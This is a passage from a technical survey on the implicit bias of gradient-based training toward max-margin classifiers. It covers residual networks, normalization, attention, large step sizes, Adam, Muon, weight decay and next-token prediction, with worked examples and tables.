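The network f(x) = v(wx + x) has one weight w with a residual connection around it and an output weight v. On a single example x = 1 with label +1, its score is vw + v. The inner product of the weights with the gradient is 2vw + v, which differs from twice the score by v, and |v| is at most ρ, the norm of the weights. The network is therefore near-homogeneous of order 2, with offset p_a(ρ) = ρ, and strong separability here means that the score exceeds ρ.

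Without the residual connection, the score is vw and the origin is a critical point. The residual connection makes the gradient at the origin nonzero, so v starts to grow. Gradient flow follows the curve v = sinh τ, w = cosh τ − 1, where the rescaled time τ goes from zero to infinity, and the condition holds at every τ > 0.

| Weights (v, w) | Loss | Threshold exp(−ρ) | Normalized margin | Modified margin |
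|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.005) | 0.9042 | 0.9046 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| (1.18, 0.54) | 0.163 | 0.274 | 1.08 | 0.31 |
| (3.63, 2.76) | 0.0000012 | 0.010 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| (10.0, 9.1) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0000014 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The ordinary normalized margin falls throughout the run, because the term v is large compared with ρ² when the weights are small. The modified margin rises, and both tend to 1/2. The homogenization is vw, and the shortest weights with vw ≥ 1 are (1, 1). Their normalized margin is 1/2, so both margins in this run converge to the maximum.

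The condition does not hold at every starting point. At (0.5, −0.5), the example has a positive score, but the loss is 0.78, above the threshold of 0.49 there. Gradient flow from this point satisfies the condition only after it passes (1, 0), where the loss is 0.37. From (−1, 0), gradient flow converges to a saddle point with loss 1, which the residual connection has moved from the origin to (0, −1).

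Cai and colleagues prove that training reaches strong separability for one residual network,

f(x) = w₁·x + w₂·x + a₁φ(w₁·x) − a₂φ(−w₂·x),

where φ is the leaky ReLU with slope α for negative inputs. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, as in the theorem of Lyu, Wang and colleagues on leaky ReLU networks. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent in the limit of small steps satisfies the condition at some point.

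Since the two halves of the network start equal, they receive equal gradients and stay equal, with w₁ = w₂ = w and a₁ = a₂ = a. The network therefore computes a linear classifier throughout the run, with output (2 + (1+α)a)·(w·x), which has the same form as v(w + 1).

### Weights that scale at different rates

Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, keep an exact scaling law but let each weight follow its own. A network is quasi-homogeneous if multiplying each weight θ_i by c^(λ_i) multiplies the output by c, for fixed rates λ_i ≥ 0. In the intercept model wx + b², the rate is 1 for w and 1/2 for b. Euler's identity becomes

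λ₁θ₁·∂f/∂θ₁ + λ₂θ₂·∂f/∂θ₂ + … = f.

This identity is exact, so the proof needs no offset. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the loss goes to zero once J is below 1, the same threshold as for homogeneous networks.

To describe the limit, Kunin and colleagues add two assumptions. The weights, rescaled along the scaling law, must converge, and the network must be unable to fit the data when the highest-rate weights are negligible. The rescaled limit is then a KKT point of a problem that minimizes the size of the highest-rate weights only. For the intercept model, this means minimizing w² alone, which is the standard support vector machine. The guarantee applies to gradient flow, whereas Nacson's theorem applies to the constrained path. But it shows only that the limit is a KKT point, and the run that stays at b = 0 also ends at one.

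The two approaches cover different examples. In the residual network v(w + 1), the rates are 1 for v and 0 for w. Kunin's argument shows that the loss goes to zero starting from (0.5, −0.5), where Cai's condition does not yet hold. But w grows without bound, and the rescaling leaves it unchanged because its rate is 0. The rescaled weights therefore have no limit, and the theorem on KKT points does not apply.

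In a fully connected ReLU network with biases, only the bias of the last layer has the highest rate. If the network can fit the data without that bias, the second assumption fails. For this case, Kunin and colleagues conjecture, much as Nacson and colleagues do, that the unnecessary highest-rate weights drop out and the same rule then applies to the weights with the next-highest rate.

Minimizing only some of the weights can produce a worse classifier. Kunin and colleagues consider two balls of radius r, one per class, centred at μ and −μ with ‖μ‖ = 1. Their classifier is linear, but some coordinates have a single weight and the others have a product of several. In the limit, training minimizes the norm of only the single weights. If the part of μ in the other coordinates has length 0.5 and r = 0.51, the resulting boundary is about 0.15 from the balls, while the max-margin boundary is 0.49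 away. As r falls to 0.5, the distance from the trained boundary to the balls shrinks to zero.

### Normalization layers

Batch normalization shifts and rescales the outputs of a layer so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, study a linear model with this step. On inputs with mean zero, it computes

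f(x) = g·(w·x)/s(w),

where s(w) is the root mean square of the scores w·x over the training examples and g is a trainable scale. The loss is non-convex in w and g together. Cao and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent with the logistic loss nevertheless drives it to zero, at a rate of 1/t, without assuming that the model already fits the data. They require some w that gives every example a correct-label score of exactly 1, which is a stronger demand than linear separability. It holds for almost all data with at least as many input dimensions as examples. The starting weights and the step size must be small, and g must start at 1.

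With batch normalization, gradient descent drives a linear classifier toward one that gives all examples scores of the same magnitude. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) and (3, 1) with label +1, and their reflections through the origin with label −1. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and the nearest examples are at distance 1 from its boundary. With batch normalization, the weight vector turns toward (1, −2), whose boundary is about 0.45 from every example.

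Cao and colleagues contrast this uniform margin with the maximum margin, which they measure as distance in the input space. The uniform margin is the largest possible when measured on the network's output. The scores divided by s(w) have a root mean square of 1, so after this division the smallest correct-label score is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all of them do. They extend the result to a convolutional linear network with a single filter, where the margins become equal across all patches of all inputs.

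For deeper networks, Kunin's theorem applies when a normalization layer precedes the last layer. The last layer's weights then have rate 1 and all earlier weights rate 0, so the limit problem penalizes only the last layer. If the network is expressive enough, Kunin and colleagues show that every global optimum of this problem shows neural collapse, meaning that the last hidden layer maps all examples of a class to one point. Their theorem on training guarantees only a KKT point, which need not show neural collapse.

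Their results also start from a loss below the threshold and cover only gradient flow. Weights whose scale does not affect the output keep a constant length under gradient flow, but they grow steadily under gradient descent with finite steps. Neither Cao's nor Kunin's paper shows that gradient descent reaches zero loss on a deep nonlinear network with normalization layers.

### Softmax attention

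An attention layer, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or image patches. It computes a number for each token, uses the softmax function to turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Cai and colleagues exclude this operation from their theory because its output is bounded.

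If the final linear layer, or head, stays fixed, the correct-label score is a weighted average of the scores that the individual tokens would receive. It cannot exceed the highest of these, so the loss has a positive infimum. Gradient descent on the attention parameters can also fail to approach that infimum. Suppose one example has three tokens with scores 1, 0 and 2, and a single attention parameter p gives them softmax weights proportional to exp(−p), 1 and exp(p). As p tends to infinity, the layer selects the third token and the logistic loss tends to its infimum, about 0.13. But if p starts below about −1.005, gradient descent with small steps sends p to minus infinity, where the layer selects the first token and the loss tends to about 0.31.

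*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that such local outcomes are typical of this model. With a fixed head, gradient descent that starts close enough to a suitable direction converges to a max-margin separator between the selected tokens and the rest. The loss function must be strictly decreasing but need not be convex, since the exponential tail comes from the softmax. Their guarantee that gradient descent selects the best token from every starting point covers only a single training example whose other tokens all have equal scores. When the head trains too, they describe the lowest-loss weights within given norm limits but do not establish what gradient descent converges to.

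Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, prove that the loss goes to zero when gradient descent trains the head and the attention weights together. For sequences of two tokens, it falls at least as fast as exp(−c·t^(1/3)) for some constant c. They assume that the weights start at zero and that the tokens are Gaussian, with one token determining the label and being longer than the other. The step lengths are prescribed and shrink over time, rather than being proportional to the gradient. The token dimension must be at least of order n⁴ for n training examples, which is 100 million for n = 100, ignoring constants.

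The required dimension is even larger when the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, are trained. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) trains the embeddings for one step and then only the vector used to compute the attention scores. It assumes that each sequence contains exactly one token that indicates its label. If the direction of this vector converges, it converges to a max-margin direction that selects all these tokens. For ten sequences of ten tokens, the theorem requires an embedding dimension of about 10⁸⁹.

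Other results describe the later stages of training in small models. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) analyses a transformer that decides whether two tokens are equal. The attention weights hardly change after an early phase, and the linear layer on top converges to the max-margin direction for the attention layer's outputs. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives a max-margin limit for a minimal attention model with squared error, under technical assumptions. According to *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), joint training of the softmax scores and the values they weight concentrates attention on few tokens, even when a more even spread would give the same prediction.

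None of these papers proves that gradient descent reaches zero loss on a transformer with several softmax attention layers, normalization and residual connections, starting from ordinary random weights.

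## Large steps, Adam, Muon and weight decay

The theorems so far mostly describe plain gradient descent with small steps and no weight penalty. In practice, people often take larger steps, use an optimizer such as Adam that rescales the gradient, and add weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Larger steps and other optimizers can change how fast the loss falls and which direction the weights take, and weight decay removes the minimum at infinity.

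### Large steps on separable data

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues observed that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks often runs at the edge of stability. The largest curvature of the loss stays near 2/η, and the loss rises and falls from step to step but declines over longer stretches. Soudry's lemma does not cover such runs, because it assumes a step size small enough that the loss never rises.

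For the logistic loss, Wu and colleagues (2023) remove that limit on the step size. The points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), both labeled +1, show how. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and the weights (w, v) give the scores 0.2w + v and 0.2w − v. The gradient for v is at most 1 in size and always pushes v toward zero, so v can overshoot, but its distance from zero never exceeds η or its starting distance, whichever is larger. The weight w always increases, and the slopes of the loss at both points eventually shrink like exp(−0.2w), so the steps in v shrink to zero.

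Lemma 1 allows steps below 4 on these points. With η = 20 and a start at (0, 1), the run looks like this.

| Steps taken | w | v | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −8.2 | 7.44 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 12.0 | −8.3 | 5.86 |
| 8 | 31.7 | 10.5 | 4.14 |
| 9 | 35.7 | −9.2 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 8.6 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 41.9 | −4.9 | 0.030 |

From step 8 on, the loss falls at every step. With the exponential loss and the same starting point and step size, the loss diverges to infinity.

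On general data, Wu and colleagues assume that the support vectors span the data and that each enters the max-margin solution with a positive coefficient. The weights then grow like log(t) along the max-margin direction and stay bounded in all directions orthogonal to it, so they converge in direction to the max-margin solution and the loss falls like 1/t. The constants in these bounds grow exponentially with η, so the theorem gives little idea of how long the oscillation lasts.

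Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, drop the condition on the support vectors and bound the length of the oscillation. They use the average loss and inputs of length at most 1, and they track the distance from the weights to a comparison point u:

‖w(t+1) − u‖² = ‖w(t) − u‖² + 2η ∇L·(u − w(t)) + η²‖∇L‖².

The last term comes from overshooting. Let u = u₁ + u₂, where u₂ = (η/2γ)w* points along the max-margin separator. If s is the average size of the slopes, the part of the middle term that involves u₂ is at most −η²s. The last term is at most η²s², which is no larger than η²s because the logistic slope never exceeds 1. The two therefore sum to at most zero at any step size. Convexity of ℓ then gives a bound on the average loss over the run, so the proof does not cover the mixed loss from the section on linear models.

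The loss drops below 1/η within about 60·max(η, n)/γ² steps for n examples. After that, it never rises again, and it decreases like 1/(ηt), up to logarithms. Running T steps with η proportional to T gives a loss of order log²T/T². On some two-point datasets, the loss can't fall faster than 1/T if it never rises during training. For a fixed η, the direction still converges to the maximum margin, because Soudry's theorem applies once the loss stops rising. If η grows with T, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cannot show that the final weights have a good margin.

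For data and steps like those in the table, their bound allows about 65,000 steps of oscillation, but the run needed only eight. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, found that the true worst case, for a fixed number of examples n and a small enough margin, is of order (log η)^k steps, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2 in d dimensions. This disproved a conjecture that the length of the oscillation is bounded for all step sizes, as it is in two dimensions. Independently, Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent with step size 1/ε reaches loss ε in a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε).

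*Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) shows that if the dataset stays fixed while η grows, about 4n/γ² steps from zero weights suffice for any target loss, even with more than two classes. For huge η, the slope of each example's loss is almost always close to 0 or 1 in size, so a step just adds the misclassified examples to the weights. This is the perceptron algorithm from 1958, which finds a separator in finitely many steps on linearly separable data. After that, a larger η only scales up the correct scores, so the loss shrinks exponentially in η. In the worst case of Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the hardest dataset changes with η.

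### Steps that grow as the loss falls

The curvature of the logistic loss shrinks with the loss, so the step can grow as training goes on. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a step of roughly η divided by the current loss. This is the same as gradient descent with a constant step on a transformed objective, which for the exponential loss is log L. The slope of log L never exceeds 1, so the cancellation above applies even for the exponential loss. After 1/γ² steps, the average of the weight vectors so far has a loss of at most exp(−γ²η/4), for any η. The paper also constructs datasets with so many examples that every method of this kind needs on the order of 1/γ² steps to separate the data.

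Gradient descent can converge fast without an oscillating loss. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* sets the step sizes in advance, given the margin γ, and the loss never rises. The step size at iteration t grows like exp((1.5γ²t)^(1/3)), up to smaller factors, and the paper guarantees a loss below its reciprocal. This guaranteed rate is slower than the exponential one in the title.

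The table compares the number of steps needed to reach loss ε, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The last column uses γ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Step size | Steps to reach loss ε | Can the loss rise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 1/(γ²ε) | No | 100,000,000 |
| Large and constant, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues | 1/(γ²√ε) | Yes | 100,000 |
| Preset and growing | log³(1/ε)/γ² | No | 260,000 |
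| η/loss with η at most 1 | log(1/ε)/γ² | No | 1,400 |
| η/loss with large η | 1/γ² | Yes | 100 |

The growing-step results in the last three rows concern the loss. Zhang and colleagues do not establish which direction the weights take for large η.

### Large steps on two-layer networks

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, divided by the width. The data must be linearly separable, and the absolute value of the activation's slope must stay between some α > 0 and 1, so that every neuron always receives a useful gradient, as with the leaky ReLU. The activation φ must also be smooth, and the difference between φ(z) and zφ′(z) must be bounded.

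Under these conditions, the average loss over the run tends to zero at any constant step size. The loss therefore eventually falls below a threshold that depends on the step size, after which it never increases and decays at a rate of 1/t. The normalized margin increases, apart from small dips, but the theorem does not guarantee that it reaches the maximum. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, violates the slope condition, but adding a multiple of the input fixes this. Cai, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the extra conditions are unnecessary.

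They also trained a four-layer GELU network, which their theorems do not cover, on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. With a step size of 0.2 the loss oscillated and then fell steadily, and with 0.005 it fell steadily throughout. In both runs the normalized margin rose once the loss was falling steadily.

### Cycles when the data are not separable

Large steps work on linearly separable data because the loss flattens as the weights move toward its minimum at infinity, so any fixed step is eventually small enough. If the data are not linearly separable, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite weights, where its curvature h is positive. Gradient descent can settle there only if the step size η is below 2/h.

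If a dataset consists of the input 1 twice, once with each label, the average loss is smallest at w = 0. The loss there is 0.69 and its second derivative h is 1/4, so the critical step size is 2/h = 8. With η = 12, gradient descent started at w = 1 settles into a cycle between w = 2.58 and w = −2.58, where the loss is 1.36.

A step size below 2/h does not always prevent this. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* that with one weight, gradient descent converges from every start if η ≤ 1/h. For any step size between 1/h and 2/h, they construct a dataset on which some starts lead to a cycle. With more weights, such datasets also exist for step sizes below 1/h. According to *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025), the known cycles rely on very large outlier inputs, so they may be rare on well-scaled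 data.

### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of ordinary length. Steepest descent does the same with other norms. If the norm is the size of the largest coordinate, the result is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the only example is (2, 1), labelled +1, and the weights start at zero. Gradient descent then moves along (2, 1) and sign descent along (1, 1). Both drive the loss to zero, and each direction has the largest margin in its own norm. For instance, (1, 1) gives the highest score among weights with no coordinate above 1.

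*Flavors of Margin* extends Lyu and Li's theorem to every such norm, for infinitely small steps. Once the exponential loss is below the same threshold of 1, it goes to zero, and the limit points are KKT points of the margin problem in the chosen norm. The smoothed margin, measured in that norm, still never falls. The proof is almost the same, because the inner product of θ with the gradient is at most ‖θ‖ times the dual norm of the gradient, and ‖θ‖ grows no faster than that dual norm.

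### Adam depends on the learning-rate schedule

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradients change slowly, every weight moves by about the learning rate η at each step, as in sign descent. For linear models on separable data, earlier work proved that Adam with a decaying learning rate maximizes the margin in the largest-coordinate norm. That work omits the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator. If the constant is kept, it eventually becomes larger than the shrinking gradient term beside it, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent, which maximizes the Euclidean margin.

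In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi show that the result also depends on the learning rate schedule. For a learning rate proportional to t^α and a homogeneous network of order L, there are two thresholds.

| Order L | Largest-coordinate margin if α is below | No fixed margin if α is above | A constant rate (α = 0) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | On the lower threshold |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | On the upper threshold |
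| 3 | −0.67 | −0.17 | Above both |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Above both |

At or between the thresholds, Adam still favours the largest-coordinate margin if the gradients converge in direction to a vector with no zero entries. This case includes a linear model with a constant learning rate.

Gronich and Vardi prove that, above the upper threshold, no fixed margin describes the limits of Adam, even for a deep linear network with one neuron per layer. On a single two-point dataset, different starting weights lead to a continuum of limit directions. This happens because old values in Adam's running average of squared gradients decay like exp(−ct), where c = −log β₂ and β₂ is Adam's memory parameter. New squared gradients shrink slightly faster, so the average keeps the proportions set by earlier gradients. Dividing by its square root then amounts to gradient descent with a separate step size for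 each weight. The limit is a KKT point of a margin problem with a weighted sum of squares whose coefficients depend on the run.

The same mechanism makes the loss fall roughly like exp(−ct/2) for any α above the lower threshold, whatever the learning rate. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps.

These results on networks differ in what they assume about the run.

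| Result | Networks | Learning rate | Assumed about the run | Loss goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flavors of Margin*, steepest descent | Homogeneous, ReLU allowed | Infinitely small steps | Loss below 1 at some time | Proved |
| *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* | Homogeneous, with continuous gradients | Decays faster than t^(1/L−1) | Direction converges to one with a positive margin | Proved |
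| Gronich and Vardi, Adam | Homogeneous, ReLU allowed | Proportional to t^α | Normalized margin stays above a positive number | Assumed |

All three describe the limit only as a KKT point and treat training as a continuous path. None shows that Adam fits the data when started from random weights.

### Muon and its stabilizing constant

Muon, a recent optimizer for large language models, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Ideal Muon replaces the gradient matrix with its polar factor, which keeps the singular vectors and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For linear models on separable data, ideal Muon maximizes the margin in that norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends this result to homogeneous networks, with KKT points of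 the margin-maximization problem in place of maximizers and the margin measured in the largest spectral norm of any layer.

Real implementations of Muon approximate the polar factor by dividing the gradient by its length plus a constant ε = 10⁻⁷, then applying a polynomial to the singular values five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that on linear models this version returns to maximizing the ordinary margin. Near zero, the usual polynomial multiplies its input by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. Once the gradient is much shorter than ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, every update is almost exactly 485/ε times the gradient, as in gradient descent. The loss then goes to zero and the weights turn toward the ordinary max-margin direction.

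The change comes very late, when the logistic loss is already of order 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem also requires a small learning rate. For the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, the upper limit is 4ε/485, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Removing ε alone does not restore the spectral margin. For the single example diag(2, 1) with label +1, the ratio of the diagonal entries is 2 in the ordinary max-margin solution and 1 in the spectral one. A simpler cubic polynomial gives a ratio of 1.57 after one round and 1.22 after two, so a fixed number of rounds leads to neither max-margin direction. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu recover the spectral margin by letting the number of rounds grow logarithmically with training time. For the cubic polynomial, this works even with a fixed ε.

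The spectral margin may not determine the classifier, either. For the example diag(1, 0), only the top-left weight affects the score, and the bottom-right weight can take any value between −1 and 1 without changing the solution's spectral norm. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, work out which solution ideal Muon reaches when some labels are wrong and each example contains its own random pattern. Muon can classify new data much better than gradient descent if all these patterns share one direction, but gradient descent can be better if they spread over many directions, even though both methods fit all the training labels.

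### Weight decay and the vanishing minimum at infinity

For gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With one weight and one example, x = 1 with label +1, the objective is

log(1 + exp(−w)) + (λ/2)w².

Its derivative is zero when λw(1 + exp(w)) = 1. The left side rises from zero without bound as w grows, so there is exactly one finite solution for every positive λ. The loss at that solution is positive, of order λ·log(1/λ). The last column gives the time at which unpenalized gradient flow, started from zero, reaches the same weight.

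| Penalty λ | Minimizer w | Logistic loss | Time without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.178 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.0053 | 194 |
| 0.000001 | 11.4 | 0.000011 | about 87,900 |

So a small penalty has much the same effect here as stopping early.

This holds for any model, because the penalty grows without limit as the weights do. As λ goes to zero, the minimizers recover the maximum margin. Each minimizer has the lowest loss of any weight vector of its length, since a vector of the same length with lower loss would have the same penalty and so a lower objective. It therefore lies on the constrained path that Nacson and colleagues studied. On linearly separable data, the lowest objective tends to zero with λ, so the loss goes to zero and the length to infinity. As the length grows along the constrained path, the normalized margin approaches its maximum.

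As λ shrinks, the direction of the regularized minimizer approaches the max-margin direction slowly. For example, the points (1, 0) and (−2, 1), both labelled +1, have the max-margin direction (1, 3), so the ratio of the second weight to the first approaches 3. For the summed logistic loss, the minimizer is (1.79, 6.28) at λ = 0.01, a ratio of 3.51, and (9.58, 29.6) at λ = 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 3.09.

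The argument also holds for homogeneous networks that can fit the data, where it gives the true maximum margin instead of a KKT point. However, it applies to global minimizers of the penalized loss, which gradient descent may not find. With three layers of one weight each, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−abc)) has no curvature at the origin, so any positive penalty turns the saddle there into a local minimum. If all three weights start equal and positive but below about 2λ, they shrink to zero and the loss stays at 0.69. Without the penalty, the loss goes to zero from the same start.

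A finite minimum also brings back a limit on the step size. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, show that steps large enough to make the objective oscillate still help. On linearly separable data, large step sizes reduce the number of steps from about κ to about √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. With the average loss, inputs of length at most 1 and regularization strength λ = 10⁻⁴, κ is at most 2,501, so √κ is at most about 50.

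AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Since Adam moves each weight by about η per step and the decay removes ηλ times the weight, no weight can grow much beyond 1/λ in absolute value. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that the limit points of AdamW are KKT points of the problem of minimizing the loss subject to a bound on the largest absolute value of any weight. Such a bound keeps the logistic loss above zero.

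## Conflicting labels, finite training time and measured margins

Most of the theorems so far require a model that can classify every training example correctly, which is impossible when a dataset contains the same input with different labels. Even when a model can fit its data, training stops after a finite time, possibly far from the limit that the theorems describe.

### One input with two labels

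Suppose a dataset contains one input four times, three times with label +1 and once with label −1. Any model gives this input a single score u, so the total logistic loss is

3·log(1 + exp(−u)) + log(1 + exp(u)).

The slope is zero where exp(u) = 3, at u = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the loss there is 2.25. No model can reach a lower loss, however many layers it has, because the loss depends only on the output. At this minimum, the model gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−u)) = 3/4, which is its frequency in the data. The weights need not diverge. With the input x = 1, a linear model trained with any step size below 2 converges to w = 1.10. Lyu and Li's theorem never applies because it requires a total loss below 0.69.

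The shape of the loss function matters more when labels conflict than on linearly separable data. The non-convex mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses from the section on linear models has its only minimum at u = 2.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89. The sigmoid loss alone adds up to 1 + 2/(1 + exp(u)), which keeps falling as u grows, so gradient descent sends the score to infinity, just as it would without the fourth label.

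### Data that are separable in part

*Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) describes what gradient descent does to a linear model on any dataset. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive correct-label score and gives no other example a negative one. Adding up one such vector for each example in the separable part gives a vector that scores all of them positively and all the others exactly zero. Among the other examples, any weight vector that gives one a positive score gives another a negative score. Their total loss therefore has a unique finite minimizer v in the space they span.

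Gradient descent with step sizes of at most 1 brings the logistic or exponential loss down to its greatest lower bound when the weights start at zero and every input has length at most 1. If the step sizes shrink like 1/√t, the weights follow the ray v + r·u, where r grows like log t and u is a unit vector. Among the directions perpendicular to all the conflicting examples, u is the max-margin direction for the separable part of the data.

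For example, take the four conflicting labels on the input (1, 0) and add the input (0.6, 0.8) with label +1. The weight vector (0, 1) gives the new example a positive score and the others a score of zero, so v = (1.10, 0) and u = (0, 1). Under gradient flow on the summed logistic loss, the first weight comes within about 1/t of 1.10. The second weight is 7.2 at time 1,000, when the weight vector is 9 degrees from u, and 15.9 at time 1,000,000, when it is still 4 degrees away. The loss converges much sooner. With a step size of 1, the average loss is at most 0.007 above its lowest value, 0.45, after 10,000 steps, by Ji and Telgarsky's bound.

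Unlike Soudry's lemma, their proof uses the convexity of ℓ, which makes the finite minimum unique.

### Next-token prediction

Language models learn to predict the next token in a text. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, points out that the same context appears repeatedly in a training text with different continuations. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" may be followed by "doctor" in one place and "lawyer" in another.

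The cross-entropy loss then has a positive floor equal to the entropy of the data. This entropy is the average of −log p over all the tokens to predict, where p is the fraction of the context's occurrences that are followed by that token. If a context is followed three times by token A and once by token B, the entropy is 2.25/4, or about 0.56 per occurrence.

Thrampoulidis trains only the last layer of a model and keeps the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the contexts, fixed. Gradient descent can approach the floor exactly when the last layer can meet two demands for every context:

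- The scores of the tokens that do follow the context differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.
- Some change of the weights leaves those differences alone and lowers the score of every token that never follows the context.

Finite weights can meet the requirement on frequencies. But softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the loss approaches its lower bound only as the weights grow without limit in the direction of the change in the second item. Both requirements can be met if the embeddings of all distinct contexts are linearly independent, because the last layer can then produce any scores for each context.

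Thrampoulidis proves that gradient descent combines a finite part and a diverging part, much as on partly separable data. Suppose that a third token, C, never follows the context above, and that the embedding is the number 1. From zero, gradient flow brings the three weights close to

(0.55, −0.55, 0) + r·(1/3, 1/3, −2/3),

where r grows like log t. The finite part makes A three times as likely as B, and the growing part drives the probability of C to zero. The average loss exceeds its floor by about 2/(3t).

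In binary classification of separable data, the direction of the weights determines every prediction. But in this example, the limiting direction (1, 1, −2) gives A and B equal scores, and only the finite part ranks A above B. A max-margin theorem that describes only the direction would therefore not identify A as the more likely next token.

A full language model also trains its embeddings, which these results do not cover. Contexts of several hundred tokens rarely repeat exactly, and a context that occurs only once has a single continuation, as in ordinary classification.

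### How much of the limit a run reaches

On linearly separable data, the loss falls like 1/t but the normalized margin approaches its maximum only like 1/log t. For example, if the data are the points (1, 0) and (−2, 1), both labelled +1, gradient flow with the exponential loss gives them scores close to log(t/7) and log(t/3) at late times.

| Time | Loss | Share of the maximum normalized margin |
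|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 98% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 99% |

Halving the gap to the maximum requires roughly squaring the training time. In this easy example little is left to gain after 1,000 units of time, but in others even fitting the data takes a long time. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) gives a two-weight problem with small parameters γ and ε. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, started at zero with a step size of at most 1, needs at least 19/(480γ²ε) steps before the point (−1/2, 3γ) gets a positive score. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is at least 396 steps.

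The weights turn slowly because their direction changes at a rate of at most the gradient's length divided by the weights' length. On separable data the gradient shrinks like 1/t and the weights grow like log t, so the total turning up to time t is at most of order log log t, which rises only from 1.9 to 3.3 between t = 1,000 and t = 10¹².

Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, uses this calculation to study early training. Bao measures progress by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the weights start more than 90 degrees from the max-margin direction, they first move to within 90 degrees of it. The cosine then rises at least as fast as a constant times log log t until it is about γ, the largest normalized margin of the data, whose inputs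 have length at most 1. On data whose average margin is close to 1, the guarantee extends to √γ. Bao also proves a lower bound of the same form. The analysis covers only small steps, and Bao lists a guarantee beyond √γ as an open problem.

The constants make this guarantee very weak. With γ = 0.5 and weights initially perpendicular to the max-margin direction, the explicit formula allows more than 10⁸⁹⁰ units of time to reach a cosine of 0.5, even with the most favourable value of its geometric constant. Gradient descent needed 17 steps in Bao's simulation with the same margin.

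The simulation is weak evidence about margin maximization. With γ = 0.1, the cosine reached 0.999 after 195 steps. But the weights started at a length of about 0.01 and the step size was 1/1,024, so by then they could have moved only about 0.2, and the exponential loss was still around 0.8 or higher. Early in training, the weights follow the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, because that is the direction of the first gradients. They do so even on data where this average differs from the max-margin direction. For the points (1, 0) and (−2, 1), the average is (−0.5, 0.5). Its cosine with the max-margin direction is 0.45, and weights in the direction of the average misclassify (1, 0).

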